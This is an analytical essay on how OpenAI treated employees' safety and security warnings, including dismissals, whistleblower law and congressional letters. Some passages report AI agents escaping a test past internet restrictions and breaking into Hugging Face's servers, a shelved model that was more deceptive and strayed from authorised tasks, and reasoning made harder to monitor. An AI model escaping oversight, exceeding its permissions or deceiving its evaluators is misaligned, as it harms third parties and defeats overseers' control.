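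People who have just been fired have little reason to flatter their employer, so the statement deserves weight. But it also supported their argument that OpenAI was abandoning a good tradition. They also had unusually good access. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, and Balesni had coordinated work on industry-wide commitments with board members and senior executives. A junior engineer worried about a launch might have found it much harder to be heard.

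Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, helped build its coding agent Codex and left about a year later, by his own account without any grievance. In an essay published in July 2025, he wrote that good ideas could come from anyone at the company and that people acted on them without waiting for permission. He thought safety was a bigger part of the company's work than outsiders assumed. He wrote that most of that work dealt with practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less of it with theoretical ones such as AI systems that seek power.

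His account is compatible with Leike's. OpenAI could have had many people working on the harms its products might cause that year while the team studying future, more capable systems was short of computing power. Open debate is also consistent with the charge of being overruled, since Leike was able to argue with the leadership for a long time, even though he lost. The favourable accounts are good evidence that safety researchers could speak up at OpenAI before October 2026, but much weaker evidence that speaking up changed what the company built or when it launched products.

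### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public accounts probably make OpenAI look worse than a random sample of its staff would, because people who resign over safety have a reason to explain themselves publicly, while contented employees usually stay and write nothing. Nobody can say by how much, because exit agreements discouraged former employees from criticizing the company before May 2024. Confidentiality obligations still apply, which helps explain why many former employees describe the culture or a loss of trust but few describe particular decisions.

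According to 爱范儿, most Hacker News comments on Robinson's essay questioned the people who write such letters. Some suspected that these writers raise moral objections only after their shares have made them rich, and one reader on X wanted every such writer to disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. Disclosure would be useful, but owning shares does not clearly give someone a reason to exaggerate, since anyone who still holds OpenAI stock loses money if their criticism hurts the company. Other commenters defended Robinson, arguing that people without savings cannot afford to speak out, and that being able to afford it does not make what someone says false.

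A former employee's new job may create a stronger conflict of interest. Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, soon after he resigned, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory of the Right to Warn letter, also work there now. They may have moved because they thought Anthropic was safer, but their employer gains when OpenAI looks careless. Ziegler also left OpenAI in 2021, so his knowledge was old by 2024, when he told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

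Current employees know the most and risk the most by speaking. All four current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing it was not necessarily dissent, since Altman has himself backed a call for the industry to slow down. The three researchers worry that their dismissal has since made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they can no longer observe this from the inside.

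## What happened to particular warnings and the people who gave them

Opinions about OpenAI's culture are hard to check, but a particular warning sometimes leaves a record of emails and replies. In several cases, enough has become public to trace at least some of what happened between the warning and what OpenAI did next.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Two employees emailed top executives because they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Reporters saw the messages, and the employees told them that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Months later, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's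 AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI overruled the employees than to say, as in the headline, that it ignored them, because executives did answer them. Like Jan Leike, the employees had already reached people who could act, so a report to the Integrity Line would have added little.

Better monitoring would probably have made a difference. In a letter to Altman on 2 September, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the tests continued. So OpenAI had some monitoring, and part of the failure was how people responded to the alerts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in late October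 the company said its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. A replay is an easier test than a live incident, because the engineers know what happened. Still, the result is the company's own evidence that what the two employees were worried about mattered.

The emails are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the employees predicted anything like an escape or had a more general worry. Casar had asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which is close to the subject of the emails. OpenAI's reply to him on 31 August left out the warnings, as he and other lawmakers later pointed out.

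Outsiders also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. The Times article, which Business Standard reprinted, describes independent security researchers who found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. They were not asking anyone to delay a launch, so resistance to dissent can't fully explain why warnings were disregarded. According to an AI-generated summary published with the Times article, OpenAI maintains that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

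### Years of warnings about security

Other employees had worried for much longer that outsiders could steal OpenAI's technology. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and took them to top leaders and the board (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026).

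The employees argued that controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

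These warnings reached the board, which the current policy does not guarantee, but by this account little changed for years. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, a better reporting channel would not fix the problem.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This account and William Saunders's Senate testimony about weak access controls could both be accurate, because he left in February 2024 and OpenAI was describing its systems in late 2026.

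OpenAI has recently made larger changes. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. On 2 November the company announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). The reassignment came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and almost four years after the earliest warnings, so the break-in is the more likely cause. The warnings may still have helped OpenAI decide what to fix.

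Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room in October. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng. A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. That allegation is much closer to employees' earlier warnings about a code repository than the recording device is.

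### Earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, warned OpenAI about its security. Soon afterwards, in April 2024, the company dismissed him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Silicon UK reported.

In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had sent it to a couple of board members after a security incident. By his account, leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

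OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner over a document he had sent to three outside researchers about six months earlier. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he called it a benign brainstorming document and said that colleagues routinely shared safety ideas this way. OpenAI denied his account, and a spokesperson said in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

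Nobody has published a record of the dismissal meeting, so it remains his word against the company's. His claim could be true even if the leak was real, because a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against someone who has annoyed its leaders. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar documents but had not written to the board.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress. She had warned that the mode would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The timing suggests a link, but here too it doesn't establish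 why the company dismissed her.

### Balesni, Korbak and Wang

The dismissals of October 2026 followed a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security team tried to find the source. Free Press Journal, summarising the Journal's reporting, says the team called Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

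Constantin reports that the team found the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs and dismissed them on 1 October.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy and nobody can check what a deleted message said. An employer could still reasonably object to staff discussing confidential work in a form that leaves no record.

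Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to The Information. In their letter, they argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their effort to get AI companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. They also say they stayed within their job mandates. In their individual accounts, they discuss quite different conduct.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak says the company dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, without giving him details or putting anything in writing. He wrote in a post, "Talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

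Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and says he removed sensitive details from documents, checked in with his managers and had support from senior leaders.

Wang says she was given access to an executive's inbox for recruiting work, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she told them she no longer needed it. By her account, she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

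Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). None of the three says that OpenAI dismissed them for filing a particular complaint. The Journal said they had campaigned inside the company for AI systems that people can monitor and outsiders can examine.

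OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Huo reports that the company told NPR the three had broken its information policies more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has not published specific findings. It could still explain its findings to the people it dismissed, even though employers often have good reason to keep personnel matters private. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to them. The researchers also say they have heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation that OpenAI never put to them.

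The company's explanation is plausible. Staff had complained for years that sensitive information was too easy to obtain, and a company that took this seriously would become stricter about what employees tell outsiders. The researchers reply that it did so without telling anyone. They say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them, and that conduct it had considered normal a month earlier became grounds for dismissal. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about the norms in 2024. Unclear rules could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI was right about all three.

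The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors
- preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models
- support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, with clear rules for those contacts

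OpenAI said publicly that it agreed with the recommendations. Its deal with four outside assessors in November partly met the first one, and eased the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such partnerships. Koch and two co-authors had seen a contradiction between Altman's endorsement of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September and OpenAI's decision, less than three weeks later, to fire people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. But a company can give some outsiders access and still forbid staff to share secrets with others. The contradiction is clearer in Korbak's case, if his account is right, because OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR.

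### What the law protects

Soon after the first reports, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, addressed whether the three legally count as whistleblowers, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He explained that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not when they disclose it to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that covers disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

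He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss them, and said he would withhold judgment until more facts came out. His argument also depends on OpenAI's stated reason being true. If the company dismissed someone for an internal warning, the protection for internal disclosures could apply, provided the law covers that kind of warning. The researchers call OpenAI's reason a pretext but have not published proof.

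The law distinguishes among outside disclosures much as OpenAI's own policy does, even though groups such as METR and Redwood may be better than a government office at judging whether a model is dangerous.

### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin counts 11 sets of questions in all, with a deadline of 13 November.

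OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. It had replied to Casar's August letter within three weeks, but he called that reply insufficient, partly because the company did not release the logs he wanted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has given staff clearer rules on outside contacts since the dismissals.

### A launch that OpenAI stopped

The best recent evidence that safety concerns can change OpenAI's decisions is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later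 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Shelving a model is expensive, especially when competitors are releasing their own. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a delay for safety, contrary to the claim that they always put launches first. But it came after the Hugging Face break-in, when Congress and the public were pressuring the company, so it may be better evidence of how OpenAI acted in late 2026 than of how it acted when it answered the two employees' emails.

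A failed test is much easier to act on than an employee's dissent, because the company has chosen the test and decided what counts as a failure, and the result doesn't depend on whether one worried person is persuasive or willing to risk their career. Dissent matters most when the tests miss something or the company runs them badly. The two employees who wrote to executives were worried about how OpenAI was monitoring its tests, a problem that a model's score would not have revealed.

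None of the warnings described here is known to have gone through the Integrity Line. Where it is public how employees raised their concerns, they wrote or spoke to executives or board members. This is only weak evidence that the hotline doesn't work, because its reports are confidential and someone whose problem OpenAI fixed would have little reason to call a journalist. The public record probably overrepresents failures, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show how many successes are missing.
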